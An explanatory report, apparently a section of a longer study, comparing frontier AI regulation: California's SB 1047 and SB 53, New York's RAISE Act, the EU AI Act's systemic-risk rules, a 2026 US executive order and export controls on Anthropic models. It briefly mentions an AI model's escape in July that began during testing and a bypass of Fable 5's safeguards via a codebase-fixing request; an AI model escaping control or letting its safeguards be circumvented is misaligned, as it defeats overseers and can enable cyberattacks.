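| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation; 30% for a repeat | $1 million | $10 million; $30 million for a repeat | $1 million; $3 million for a repeat |
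| Main overseer | Attorney general, with a new board | Attorney general and emergency services office | Attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $13.6 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $136 million to train, more than 13 times the maximum in either law that survived.

Although Hochul's version was weaker in some respects, it lets the new office write its own rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York could add detail to developers' duties without passing another law. The office can also accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's, so companies would not have to report the same event twice.

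New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act a week after President Trump ordered an effort to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The threat of a federal lawsuit did not stop her, though it gave her a reason to keep the act's wording close to that of California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the act and asked for a national law.

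### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and sorted AI systems by the risks of their intended uses. General-purpose models fit this system poorly because they have no single use. ChatGPT's popularity made the problem urgent, and the European Parliament's draft of June 2023 was the first version of the act to take full account of it, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter's *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). Brando Benifei was one of the two members who led the Parliament's work on the act.

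That November, France, Germany and Italy came close to stopping the new rules. Under pressure from their own AI companies, they wanted the industry to regulate itself through a code of conduct (Taylor Wessing, 2023). They also wanted no sanctions at first, Agence Europe reported. The Commission proposed a compromise that kept stricter rules for the most powerful models but weakened the text overall. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session, and the Parliament approved the act by 523 votes to 46 the following March.

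The three governments got part of what they wanted. The duties are binding, but developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and the Commission could not fine anyone for the first year after the duties began in August 2025.

The EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules apply to general-purpose models, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* also lets the Commission add a model that used less computation if its capabilities or impact are comparable. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Crossing the threshold isn't an offence, but the developer must then notify the Commission, test the model (partly by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

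The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the steps. Officials can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model themselves or send independent experts. If they find a breach or a serious systemic risk, they can require the developer to address it and, in the most extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would exceed €9 billion.

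The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators get a model's weights, its source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. Evaluators can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what they tested. Marius Hobbhahn asked the US Senate for employee-level access in September, two months after the EU adopted it. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

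It is uncertain how often the European Commission will use these powers. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Commission's first choice is to hold technical discussions with companies. Christoph thinks the responsible unit is too small, and cites a recommendation that it grow to at least 160 staff by 2030. The AI Act also exempts models used purely for research and development before they reach the market. A developer could invoke that exemption after an escape like July's, which began in a test.

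### Licensing without a licensing law

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The White House drafted an order that would let the government examine such models before release, if their developers agreed. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Trump called off the May signing about three hours beforehand. David Sacks had telephoned him that morning, reportedly to pass on fears that a voluntary system would turn into licensing and help China catch up. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory testing.

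Trump signed a milder version of the executive order on 2 June. The draft would have given officials up to 90 days of early access, and the signed order gave them up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be for the order to cover it. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

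Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. It replied that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard across the industry would halt nearly every new release.

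US law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as customers abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Officials let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June, and access to both models was back to normal on 1 July. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had promised to give federal testers its future frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval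 for a broad launch on 8 July.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He explained in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that officials set the standard a model must meet, decide who gets it early and approve its public release date, as a licensing agency does. In his view, these steps amount to licensing only together, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

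There is strong evidence that officials controlled two companies' releases that summer, but weaker evidence that they run a lasting system. OpenAI agreed to a request that it could probably have legally refused. The administration finalised its framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* accurately described the text of the June order as light-touch, but it came out too early to account for the export controls.

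Openly compulsory permits would need a statute to authorize them, as Just Security argues. Export controls have one, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. A developer could still sue, but a lawsuit can outlast a frontier model's lead over its competitors, so most developers would probably rather negotiate.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that without a published standard, nobody can tell whether officials acted because of a danger or a grudge. The Pentagon had already quarrelled with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law.

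### Enacted and failed measures compared

The table lists measures roughly from mildest to strictest. Times for enacted laws run from introduction to the date each took or takes effect, except for the EU, where they run to the start of enforcement.

| Measure | What it can stop | Who controlled the agenda | What supporters conceded | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Nothing; early access is voluntary | The president | Access cut from 90 days to 30 | About two months from the Mythos announcement |
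| SB 53 | No release, if the developer reports and follows its own plan | Legislative majority, then the governor | Nearly all of SB 1047's controls on development and release | 12 months |
| RAISE Act as amended | Much the same | Legislative majority, then the governor | The release ban and nine-tenths of the maximum fines | About 22 months |
| S. 2938 (not enacted) | Release by a developer that won't cooperate | Chair of Senate Commerce | Nothing | 14 months in committee |
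| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Legislative majority, then the governor | A larger agency; some lawsuits before harm | Nearly 8 months to the veto |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Sale of a model, after a breach or serious risk | The Commission, then Parliament and governments | Lighter duties; a year without fines | Over 5 years |
| Export controls, June 2026 | Access by any foreigner, in practice by everyone | Commerce Department | Lifted after Anthropic made promises | Immediate; lasted 19 days |
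| Sobel's ban bill (not enacted) | Development of superintelligence | UK government, which refuses to back it | Nothing | Stalled since September 2026 |

The fate of these proposals depended more on who controlled the agenda than on how strict they were. S. 2938 is milder than the EU's rules but has not advanced, because one committee chair can ignore it. Wiener and Bores belonged to the majority party in legislatures where a simple majority can pass a bill. The European Parliament could add its rules to an act that was already advancing and that governments wanted for other reasons, much as members of Congress try to attach provisions to the defence bill.

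Strictness mattered once a bill reached someone who could refuse to sign it. In California, the milder bill became law. The two years come close to a controlled comparison because the bills' author, the governor and most of the industry were the same. The comparison is imperfect because by September 2025 Newsom also had his experts' report, and the US Senate had just voted to let states keep regulating AI.

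Industry opposition weakened every enacted law but blocked none of them. Rivalry with China was also less of an obstacle than Trump's words suggest. He postponed the May order because he didn't want to endanger America's lead, but within weeks his administration withdrew one of the country's most capable models for 19 days. During that time, a specific security fear evidently outweighed the general argument for speed.

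### Does any of these rules limit capability?

No law or order listed above forbids developers from training a model above a set level of capability. The EU comes closest, because developers must reduce systemic risks and the Commission can remove a model from the market if they don't. But a very capable model with good safeguards could stay on sale. The bans on "unreasonable risk" in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act similarly restricted releases but not research.

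The June order defines the models it covers by what they can do, not by how much computation they used. A capability limit would need such a definition, but the order uses it only to identify models that officials would like to see early. The export controls removed two very capable models from the market, but the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. When it lifted the controls, both models returned with the same underlying abilities.

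### What legislators' support contributed

In California, Wiener persisted through two bills. The first led Newsom to commission the experts' report, and the second put much of that report into law. Newsom had more influence than Wiener over how strict the law would be. In New York, legislators passed a strong bill and then almost unanimously accepted a weaker one, so their votes secured a law but did not protect the original bill's main prohibition.

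Members of the European Parliament had more influence because the AI Act could not pass without their consent. They used that influence to get binding rules for general-purpose models despite opposition from three of the largest member states. This is the clearest case here of legislators making a rule stricter than the executive side would have chosen.

Congress contributed almost nothing to the executive actions of 2026 apart from the export control law, which it passed in 2018 for other purposes. Several senators have since written to the administration asking about its unpublished framework, but their letters don't oblige it to answer.
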